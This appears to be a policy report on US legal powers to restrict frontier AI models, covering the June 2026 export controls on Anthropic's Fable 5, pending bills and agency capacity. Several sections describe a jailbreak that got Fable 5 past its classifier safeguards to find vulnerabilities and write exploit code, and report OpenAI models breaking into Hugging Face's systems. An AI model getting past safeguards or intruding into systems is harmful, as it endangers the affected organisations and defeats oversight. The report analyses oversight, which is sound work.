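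The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick gave. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is a regulation covering exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The regulation is a weak basis for an order that treated a Canadian customer the same as a Russian one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

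Lawyers disagree more fundamentally about whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A foreign customer sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the model stays on the company's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS did not treat similar remote use of software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring such use under export law. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked the power to regulate such use.

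The department could reply that customers can extract much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. In response, the essay in Harvard Law Review compares models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but giving that version to a foreigner in the United States still does not count as an export.

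Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests that some of a model's answers might be controlled technology, for example if they help someone develop a cyber weapon. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole rather than dangerous answers. Under Rozenshtein's theory, a ban on all foreign access would need evidence that Anthropic's filters were failing, and the company disputed that they were. The case against treating ordinary customer access as an export seems stronger, although no court had settled the question.

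The government has a better case on model weights. Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit for export law, and the Harvard essay accepts that giving a foreign employee direct access to weights is probably a release of technology. For a model that a company uses only internally, BIS could probably require a licence for foreign engineers who handle the weights, but a foreign researcher who only sends prompts through an internal tool is in much the same position as a customer.

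Export law would still leave American citizens and permanent residents free to run the model. Rozenshtein warns that a ban could also backfire by removing some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. But BIS can attach conditions to a licence, so it could let foreign staff return once the company had improved its security. This would enforce a safeguard indirectly, and it would work best on a company that depends heavily on foreign engineers.

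Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It argued that the letter "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest", according to the defence and security publication War on the Rocks. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may decide there is nothing left to rule on. Future controls could easily be withdrawn before a court rules too, because a company has strong reasons to negotiate when its main product is offline.

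The June episode also made the voluntary review harder to refuse in practice. Kessler warned at the July hearing that his bureau has ways to restrict the spread of a model whose developer avoids the review, S&P Global reported. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes the review as voluntary but "backed by the threat of immediate imposition of export controls". *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. When the administration then cleared a broad launch, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, concluded that government approval of releases had become a formal practice. That overstates the legal position, since Trump's order rules out mandatory clearance, but few companies would ignore a government request to limit a release after what happened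 to Anthropic.

### Powers over production and emergencies

The Defense Production Act is better suited to making a company do something than to making it stop. The president can require companies to put government orders first, and can allocate materials, services and facilities to promote the national defence. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to make Anthropic provide its technology on the Pentagon's terms. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) concluded that the law's ambiguities could help either side, and that whether he could do this depended on exactly what he demanded.

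To delay a model, the president would have to argue that the power to allocate facilities includes stopping a company from training or running the model on its own computers. The company would reply that a law about supplying the military does not give the president control over AI development. The government might win a dispute over a particular data centre it urgently needed for defence work, but a general safety halt would be much harder to defend.

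The act more clearly supports smaller steps. The president could use it to restore something like the 2023 reporting rule, which would require the hypothetical developer to describe its security. Officials could also give the company priority for scarce equipment or specialist contractors.

Another provision, section 708, lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). With the section 708 defence, the invented developer and a rival close behind it might agree to hold back until both had better security. The government would have to be willing to sponsor the agreement, and it could not force the rival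 to sign.

Lawyers disagree about how useful the International Emergency Economic Powers Act would be for overseeing AI models. The act lets the president block transactions and property in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a memo from the Institute for Law & AI, counted it among the promising powers for overseeing models, along with export rules and the Defense Production Act. A later analysis on the legal site Lawfare of whether the president could make developers submit models for vetting found that the act could be "dismissed fairly easily".

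The two analyses partly address different questions, since a power to track foreign customers need not include a power to vet every model. The act also exempts "informational materials", and Legion LegalTech argues that the exemption covers Fable's answers. The foreign connection is a larger problem in applying the act to the invented developer. The president could cite foreign spies as the threat, but the act works by restricting foreign dealings, and an American company that uses its own model on its own servers may have none.

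Neither law clearly allows the government to take over a model. The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even to avoid a strike during the Korean War. To get control of a model, the government would have to negotiate for it or ask Congress for a new law.

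### Contracts, consumer protection, courts and governors

The government can refuse to buy from a developer. In February 2026, after the dispute over military use, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The main defence statute on such risks concerns the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system, which does not easily fit an American company that disagrees about contract terms. Rozenshtein called the designation legally dubious, and Anthropic was still challenging the Pentagon's blacklisting in court that June.

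An exclusion can cost a company a lot of money, but the company may still train and run its models. The Pentagon also used this power against a developer that resisted its demands, so it is not a dependable way to enforce safeguards. The government could make better use of procurement by requiring every AI supplier to meet a certain level of weight security. It has wide freedom to set such conditions, although a company could decline them by giving up the contract.

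The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices. If a developer told customers that it met its security standard when it did not, the commission could ask a court for an injunction or start its own, much slower proceedings. Its settlements have required companies to delete algorithms, as the photo app company Everalbum agreed to do in 2021. But a developer that sends an honest notice is not deceiving the government. The commission can also act against unfair practices, but only if they cause or are likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, and a research model that never leaves the company has no consumers.

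Clayton has argued that consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with AI harms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. These laws give companies a reason to be careful, but they mostly apply after someone has bought a product or suffered an injury.

A judge can halt an activity within hours, but only if a party with a valid legal claim asks for it and shows that irreparable harm is likely. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapon design and lets the government seek injunctions. In 1979 a federal judge used the Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, although the government dropped the case once similar material appeared elsewhere. No comparable statute covers a model that can automate AI research. A state attorney general could claim that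 the model was a public nuisance, an old type of claim against conduct that endangers a community, but a court would probably hesitate to restrain a model that had not harmed anyone.

Governors also have emergency powers, which SB 53 leaves intact. Under California's Emergency Services Act, the governor can proclaim a state of emergency over a disaster or "extreme peril", and the Act lists cyberterrorism as a cause. The governor can then issue orders with the force of law and use private property to respond. If a stolen model were already attacking hospitals, a governor might plausibly order a developer to shut down related systems. A warning that someone could steal the weights within the next year is a much weaker basis. The company would argue that no emergency existed, and probably also that protecting American technology from foreign spies is a federal responsibility. Newsom asked for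 ideas on a kill switch in September, which suggests he does not think his existing powers provide an adequate one.

### Bills in Congress

Bullock and colleagues concluded in 2024 that a robust system for licensing frontier models "would almost certainly require new legislation". The June order has strengthened the case for such legislation, since the department had to rely on a law written for other purposes.

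The most direct proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, forbid companies to deploy the most advanced systems unless they took part, and fine violators at least $1 million a day. Because the ban applies to deployment, a developer that kept its model for its own research could probably avoid it. The bill has not become law.

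Other proposals would require tests or disclosure but do not clearly let an official halt a model. The Congressional Research Service mentions the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require certain systems to be evaluated before deployment, and a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers transparency and security testing. According to Crowell & Moring, the FRONTIER Act from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan covers internal risk management, corporate governance and outside evaluation. The Remote Access Security Act would settle one of the disputes over the June letter by giving BIS clear authority over foreign remote access, but it would add no power over domestic use. Bills not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress.

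AI companies have asked for a power to block releases. Days before the June letter, Amodei argued in an essay that the government should be able to block or deter deployment of a model if it found the risks unacceptable after an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism. After the letter, Anthropic repeated its support for a power to block unsafe deployments under a transparent and fair statutory process. Both statements concern deployment, but a statute that covered the invented developer would also have to let an agency restrict training and internal use, which companies may be less keen to accept.

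### What could happen to the invented developer

Suppose the developer tells CAISI about its year-long security gap and the rival close behind it.

The government could lawfully offer security help immediately and ask the developer to isolate the model in the meantime. It could use the Defense Production Act to demand details from both companies, although the rival might challenge this. BIS could send a letter requiring a licence for foreign staff who handle the weights. An order to stop using the model altogether would need a novel legal argument, and the developer would have a good chance of defeating it in court, perhaps within weeks.

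The administration's stated views suggest it would not try to stop or restrict a model. Clayton has rejected a pause in developing more advanced models and told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". The Super Intelligence Force's charter warns against overregulation. Officials who think this way may see a model that speeds up AI research as a national advantage, and would probably prefer to protect it while the work continued. They might also want to use it themselves.

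But the same administration, despite opposing regulation, restricted Anthropic ten days after Trump ruled out mandatory licensing. Officials worried that foreigners could get hold of a dangerous ability, and poorly protected weights raise the same worry. The response to a notice might also depend heavily on the company's relationship with the government, so two companies that sent the same notice could receive very different replies. Rozenshtein noted reports that the administration had no plans to restrict comparable models from other developers, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order against Anthropic.

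The most likely order would be a letter to the developer about its model weights and foreign staff. The developer could comply by taking those employees off the project and still keep the model running. It would then have fewer engineers to close the security gap, while the rival carried on as before.

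## What happened when governments were told?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a warning from Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners. This is the strongest official response so far to a warning about an AI model. Developers have sometimes told officials or the public about dangerous abilities in their own models, but none of the main cases from 2025 and 2026 is a clear example of a company telling a government that it could not meet its own safeguards and wanted to carry on.

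The table lists eight cases. The last two involve a different kind of notice because they are incidents, in which the trouble had already happened.

| Case | What prompted it | Who learned, and when | What followed | What the developer had already decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic), May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed stronger safeguards | US and UK testing institutes, before release; no public record of a notice under Anthropic's policy | Release under the stronger safeguards | To apply the safeguards, after launching its previous model |
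| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic), April 2026 | Advanced cyber ability | Federal offices, in close contact with Anthropic from about 21 April | Executive order on 2 June | To give the model only to selected partners |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic), June 2026 | Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards | US government, from Amazon, by 12 June | Export restrictions from 12 to 30 June | To release both models, on 9 June |
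| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI), June 2026 | Advanced capabilities | White House, before release | Request for a limited release, which OpenAI accepted | To prepare a release |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), August to September 2026 | Possible, then confirmed, Critical cyber ability | The public, on 7 August and 1 September | Release from 3 September | To strengthen its safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI), autumn 2026 | OpenAI needed more time to meet its standards | The public | No release | To shelve the release |
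| Incident: Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI models broke into the company's systems | The public, after the break-in | EU information requests in August; California order on 18 September | The breach had already happened |
| Incident: Australian Medicare portal, June 2026 | Access to the portal on 18 June | Australian government, on 10 September | The report came 84 days after the access | The access had already happened |

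### Did Anthropic send a notice about Claude Opus 4?

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Its policy at the time committed it to notifying a US government entity about any model that needed more than ASL-2 protections. There appears to be no public record of such a notice. Anthropic does not mention one in its report on the decision, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), or in its shorter announcement.

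Anthropic could argue that the clause did not apply, because it had not determined that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. The model did much better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on weapons-related tests, and some outside testers said its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested. Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025) describes a trial in which people planned how to acquire biological weapons. People using Opus 4 produced plans 2.53 times as good as those of people who had only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution and said it might remove them later.

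This argument is not very convincing. In the policy's glossary, Anthropic described ASL-3 as "required when a model cannot be certified as ASL-2 appropriate". Anthropic could not certify Opus 4 as ASL-2 appropriate, so on the more natural reading it owed the government a notice.

The lack of a public record is only weak evidence that Anthropic sent no notice. It never promised to publish its notices, and it could have told an official privately. Anthropic has admitted small lapses on its policy page, such as finishing one round of tests three days late, but it can only report lapses it has noticed. An outside review of the kind the policy promised could have established whether Anthropic sent a notice, if the review covered this clause.

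Techzim reports that the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, and UK AISI both tested Opus 4 before release. Federal testers would therefore have learned little about the model's abilities from a notice, but they could have learned something about its safeguards, which had just changed.

On 14 May, in the same month as the release, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but now it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. An official who heard only that ASL-3 was in place would not have known that the standard had become slightly easier to meet. Anthropic did publish the change, though, and its report on Opus 4 was fairly open about unfinished work. Anthropic had begun to limit how fast data could leave its secure systems, which would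 slow the theft of model weights because they are so large, but it called these controls preliminary. It was also still removing exceptions and bypasses to its security rules.

An official notice would not have changed the decision. Anthropic had decided after launching Sonnet 3.7 to apply the stronger safeguards to its next most advanced model. The notice clause also set no deadline, so Anthropic could have sent its notice after the release.

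A harder case came in February 2026, when Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research. It wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that the model had crossed it, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would have liked. Anthropic had promised to write a report on sabotage risk for each new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and on 10 February it published a version for outsiders. Two weeks later it dropped the notice clause. Anthropic therefore shared its doubts with everyone, including the government, but made no particular official responsible for considering them.

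### Official contacts over Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted the partners "to secure the world's most critical software". Anthropic had dropped the notice clause from its own policy two months earlier, so the policy did not cover anything the company told US officials about the model.

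Anthropic described some of this contact in *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June 2026. It wrote that it had worked closely with the government for the previous ten weeks (since about 21 April), as officials developed the executive order on AI that Trump signed on 2 June. It said it had dealt with CAISI, two White House offices (one for cyber policy and one for science), the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies.

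These discussions very probably touched on Mythos Preview, since the order is largely about models with advanced cyber abilities. But Anthropic described the discussions as work on the government's general approach, not as briefings about one model. Anthropic had also already restricted the model's release, so officials did not have to decide whether to stop a public launch.

### The order against Fable 5

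On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the public and had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had used.

Many of these safeguards depended on classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each conversation and block dangerous requests. When they blocked a request to Fable 5, the older model Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to also block many harmless requests, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be some distance from anything dangerous.

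A jailbreak is a technique for getting past such safeguards. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of blocked abilities, while a narrow one unlocks a specific behaviour. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak.

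Amazon's researchers then found a narrower method that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Amazon warned the government. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic disputes this and says the method exposed nothing unique to Mythos.

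The accounts of Friday 12 June also conflict. A source familiar with the calls told Fox Business that Anthropic had brushed off the government's first concerns. An official said the company had claimed that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic replied that there was no retreat, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and that the company never refused to fix anything. In this account, the government gave no details in the first call and only asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*, which draws on Axios reporting, mentions the same demand.

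Lutnick's letter imposing the licence requirement reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

Anthropic then tested the claim and found that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same attack code. Anthropic named models and specified the task, so others could in principle check this version of the marginal-risk argument. Cybersecurity Dive notes that a coalition of leading security experts also argued that weaker models had the same problem.

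The evidence favours Anthropic on the method that Amazon found. The company had an obvious interest in the result, but the government has not published an analysis that contradicts it. The tests are weaker evidence of whether Fable 5 was safe in general. Anthropic expects someone to find universal jailbreaks eventually, and says perfect resistance is probably impossible for any developer.

### How the restrictions ended

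Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, one part of the Commerce Department thought well of the safeguards that had led another part to restrict the model.

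Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June, citing "significant progress" in a letter that Fortune (2026) describes. This let Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, come back first, but only for users the government had approved. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the day after he lifted the remaining controls. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown had been negotiating with Lutnick. Lutnick wrote that the company had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models.

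The order restricted people by nationality, but the main fix Anthropic described was a filter that applies to all users. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear what the company had changed to address the department's concerns, particularly about foreign access. Perhaps officials mainly wanted the model offline until someone had dealt with the jailbreak, and restricting foreigners was the quickest way to do that.

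Anthropic also made new promises to the government, outside its Responsible Scaling Policy. When it identifies significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, it will "notify appropriate government counterparts" and share its new safeguards for independent testing. It will give designated officials early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will assign technical staff to work with the government's testers and give officials its threat reports before publishing them.

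The first of these promises is closer to a notice about failing safeguards than anything in Anthropic's current policy. But it still lets Anthropic decide which jailbreaks are significant and which officials are appropriate, and it sets no deadline beyond "quickly". It also covers only safeguards on use, so Anthropic could keep it without ever telling an official that a foreign state could steal its model weights.

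### Releases that OpenAI limited or held back

Gold reports that before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, the White House asked the company to limit it to a small number of government-approved partners because of the model's advanced capabilities. Altman announced on 26 June that OpenAI would do so, at first with a preview version. OpenAI complied but said it did not believe this process should become "the long-term default".

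This is the only case in the table where officials clearly changed a release before it happened. They did it with a request, two weeks after Anthropic's models had gone offline. Ghaffary and Eastland write that OpenAI acted under pressure from the administration, which seems accurate. The episode is therefore weak evidence that developers will follow official advice without a recent example of what might happen if they refuse.

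The case of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was different, because the company warned the public about the model's cyber abilities before the release began on 3 September. A government that waited for the firm Critical classification on 1 September would have had two days to work before the release, while one that acted on the uncertain statement of 7 August would have had 27. A notice that a developer "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a threshold may be awkward to write and easy to dismiss, but in this case it was a much more useful warning than the firm classification.

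OpenAI decided how to classify Astra, which safeguards to add and when to release it. The public statements gave any government that followed them a chance to object, but the release did not depend on a reply.

Of the eight cases, GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to an unresolved threshold crossing in which the developer did what the original frameworks asked. OpenAI decided on its own to shelve the release. Telling a government is fairly easy in this situation because the company has already dealt with the most urgent part of the problem. The company could still need help, for example with security, since holding back a release does not protect the model's weights.

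### Reports of incidents

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, officials could see that something had gone wrong and did not have to judge a forecast. Several responded within weeks. The European Commission sent information requests in August, and Newsom issued an order to California agencies in September.

Both responses concerned rules and information for the whole industry, and neither stopped a particular model. They also followed several incidents, so the Hugging Face incident alone may not have prompted them. Still, officials in two governments acted publicly, and no one can show that officials did so in the threshold case of Claude Opus 4.

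Reporting was much slower in the Australian case. A portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, was accessed on 18 June, and the Australian government received a report 12 weeks later, on 10 September.

The much shorter deadlines in the EU's Code and California's law run only from discovery. If the developer didn't discover what its model had done until September, it may have reported promptly, and the failure was in monitoring. If it knew in June, someone delayed the report. These explanations call for different remedies, because a shorter deadline doesn't help when a developer hasn't noticed what its model did. Either way, the report came too late to help the government limit any damage in the first weeks.

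### How fast officials acted, and on what evidence

The Commerce Department acted three days after the launch of Fable 5, apparently within hours of its first call to Anthropic. The withdrawal was just as fast. Finding out how serious the problem was took much longer, and the restrictions lasted 18 days.

The government may not always be able to respond to a notice in a day. In this case, the department already had a power it could use by letter, and Amazon had given it something concrete. It was also unusually easy to make Anthropic take its product offline, because the company could not check its users' nationality and so had to shut off everyone. A drawback of acting so quickly was that officials took the product offline worldwide before giving Anthropic written evidence. Anthropic says that hundreds of millions of people had access to the product.

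The government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and multiple sources told Fox Business that officials had made clear to Anthropic that the release would be the first test case for the June executive order. This did not prevent the confrontation. A warning from an outside company influenced the department more in three days than the official testing had in the weeks before.

One reason may be that nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak must be before a government should act. Anthropic has since started to draft a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would give a jailbreak four scores:

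- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already allow;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort someone needs to turn it into an attack;
- how easily someone could find or obtain it.

Amazon's method would probably score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work. The criterion is sensible for judging a single jailbreak, but it builds the marginal-risk argument into the scale. As other companies release stronger models, the same jailbreak would score lower without becoming any less dangerous. Governments might want some say in that part of the scale, since the companies drafting it have an interest in the result.

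The public has had to rely mostly on Anthropic's account of these events. Just Security noted in June that the government had not published the order. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Other officials criticised Anthropic anonymously. Anthropic has been more open than the government, publishing a statement the same evening and a detailed account on 30 June. However, the company was defending its product, and its account gives CAISI's opinion in a single favourable sentence.

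The episode might make some developers more willing to talk to officials early, since a surprise went badly for Anthropic. It might equally make developers reluctant to put a weakness in writing, because an official could use the document to take the product offline. One case is not enough to determine which effect is stronger.

### Notices that left no trace

The eight cases are the ones that became public, usually because of a launch, an order or a break-in. The table would not include a developer that privately told CAISI about a missing safeguard and quietly fixed it with CAISI, or one that had the same problem and told nobody. So we can't reliably estimate from these cases how often developers send notices or how often officials act on them.

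All of the eight cases except the Medicare case involve models from Anthropic or OpenAI. None involves Google, although its clause on informing governments was in force the whole time. Google may never have found a risk that met the clause's conditions, or it may have sent a notice and kept it confidential, as the clause allows.

The US cases also come from a single administration. Anthropic was already in a dispute with it, having sued the Pentagon for designating the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, stayed on the market. Officials may have treated the two models differently because they were worried about Fable 5's underlying Mythos abilities, which GPT-5.5 lacked, or because of the dispute with Anthropic. With only one order as evidence, nobody outside the government can tell how much each reason mattered.

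None of the official actions dealt with a company that could not protect its model weights, or with a model that its developer used only internally. Anthropic could train a new classifier in under three weeks, and the government kept its restrictions for about as long. The hypothetical developer needs at least a year to reach adequate security, and no government is publicly known to have kept a model out of use for close to that long.

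## Could an agency decide in time?

An agency would struggle to decide in time if it started considering the problem only when a notice arrived. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models within hours in June 2026, but Amazon had given the department a working jailbreak and Anthropic had a public product to withdraw. An official who learns that a developer is a year away from adequate security has to judge what might happen. The agencies most likely to receive the notice also lack money, staff or legal powers.

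US regulators have long dealt with nuclear plants and banks that cannot meet a safety limit. They write most of the response into the rules beforehand, so nobody has to invent it in an emergency.

### What a notice leaves out

Google DeepMind says it may tell an authority about the model's relevant characteristics and test results, and about the company's plans for safeguards. An official would need to know more than that before giving an order.

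| What the official needs to know | Does Google's list cover it? | Who else might know |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Yes | Government testers |
| Whether the tests are reliable | Partly: test design and robustness checks | Outside testers with access to the model |
| Where the weights are and who can reach them | No | Only the developer |
| What rivals have and how well they protect it | No | The rivals |
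| Whether a state is trying to steal the model | No | Intelligence agencies |
| What each possible order would achieve | Partly: the expected effect of the company's own plans | Security specialists |

An official can't simply accept the test results, because the developer chose the tests and has an interest in the outcome. Google DeepMind also acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

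A summary of results can hide how the model got them. In the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the researcher Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an AI agent that books a flight. Older tests check only whether it booked the right flight, so they can miss a serious mistake along the way. Testers checking a claim that a model can automate research would want the full record of its work. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed only because the question was flawed.

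The developer can't say much about its rivals, but CAISI might be able to. According to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*, it signed voluntary testing agreements with those three companies on 5 May 2026, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. Testers who have seen several companies' models can compare the models' abilities, but they would still know little about how well each company protects its weights, which is the question in the invented case.

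The official also has to predict the effect of each order. A ban on internal use would stop the automated research but would not protect the weights. Moving the weights to an isolated cluster would make theft harder but slow the work. Only people who know the company's systems well could choose sensibly between such orders.

### What the agencies have

CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Institute for Progress counted about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year because CAISI also had a loan from a federal technology fund. The think tank's mid-range estimate for the cost of one technical employee is about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people, with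 nothing left for computing.

The administration requested $27 million for CAISI for the 2027 fiscal year. The Institute for Progress estimated that CAISI would need $84 million to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan, and $26 million for a minimal version. Those tasks include building tests, running them and sharing the results. They don't include responding to an urgent notice from a developer, so even $84 million might not cover that.

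Leadership is perhaps a bigger problem than money. The centre's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has since also served as acting director. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Lutnick had already invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. A developer that sent a notice to CAISI might not know whether the Commerce Department or the White House would handle it.

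CAISI has also stopped publishing its test results. On 30 June, Senator Budd's office (2026) released his letter asking the White House about reports that officials had ordered this. Publication would let other agencies and outside experts check CAISI's methods before anyone had to rely on them in a hurry. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the House Science Committee advanced a bill in June to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding. The bill would at least make CAISI harder to abolish or rename.

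CAISI can call on people with access to classified information. Its TRAINS taskforce brings in experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. This could help CAISI judge whether a foreign state is trying to steal the weights. None of the agencies in the table below appears to publish how many of its own staff hold security clearances.

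| | Money | Staff | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million a year | No current public figure | By agreement |
| UK AISI | Roughly $80 million a year, judging by the Associated Press comparison | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | By agreement |
| AI Office | No separate public figure for model safety | More than 125 in 2025, across all its work | Legal power to demand it |
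| Cal OES | No public figure for AI work | No public figure for AI work | None under SB 53 |

UK AISI is probably the best prepared of the four to judge a notice, though it can only advise. The AI Office can demand access to the model but has fewer specialists, and its staff also write guidance, fund research and promote the use of AI. In 2025 the Commission issued a tender worth about €9 million for contractors to help it assess dangerous capabilities. The Office can also consult a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts.

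Cal OES runs a warning centre around the clock for earthquakes, fires and other disasters, so someone would read an urgent message even at night. But that person would have no model to test and no authority under SB 53 to stop anything.

### Exercises and a real test

In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil, Smith and colleagues examined the US government's ability to handle three situations, including the theft of a powerful model's weights by a foreign actor. They found gaps in its ability to detect and respond to such threats, and recommended that officials plan in advance for plausible emergencies, as they do for pandemics and terrorism.

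In 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American infrastructure against cyber attacks, held two tabletop exercises in which officials and company staff talked through an invented AI security incident. CISA used the exercises to write a voluntary playbook for sharing information about attacks and security flaws, which it published in January 2025. No government appears to have published an exercise about a developer reporting that it has a dangerous model it cannot protect.

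The release of Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026 was an unplanned test of the government's readiness. The Institute for Progress concluded that the federal government was "largely unprepared", despite more than a year of warnings about abilities like the model's. The White House hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. Weeks after the release, CISA still did not have access to the model.

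This is fairly strong evidence about speed, because Anthropic was cooperating and officials only had to arrange access and tell the right people. After a notice about missing safeguards, officials would have to do all that and also make a decision.

### How a nuclear plant responds

The licence of a US nuclear reactor includes technical specifications, which list the equipment that must work while the reactor runs. Under section 50.36 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) regulations, an operator that does not meet one of these requirements must shut the reactor down or follow a remedy that the specifications allow.

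The NRC's standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors set repair deadlines before equipment fails. A plant normally has two emergency diesel generators, which power the cooling systems if the plant loses outside electricity. If one generator fails, the operator generally has 72 hours to repair it. If both fail, the operator has two hours to restore one of them. An operator that misses the deadline must stop the nuclear reaction within six hours and bring the plant to a cold shutdown within 36. Many plants have negotiated longer repair times for a single generator, but they did so in advance.

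If failures combine in a way for which the specifications give no specific remedy, the operator must start preparing to shut down within one hour, stop the reaction within seven hours and reach cold shutdown within 37 hours.

The operator must notify the NRC within four hours of starting a shutdown that the specifications require. The shutdown is already under way by then, so plant safety doesn't depend on how quickly the NRC replies.

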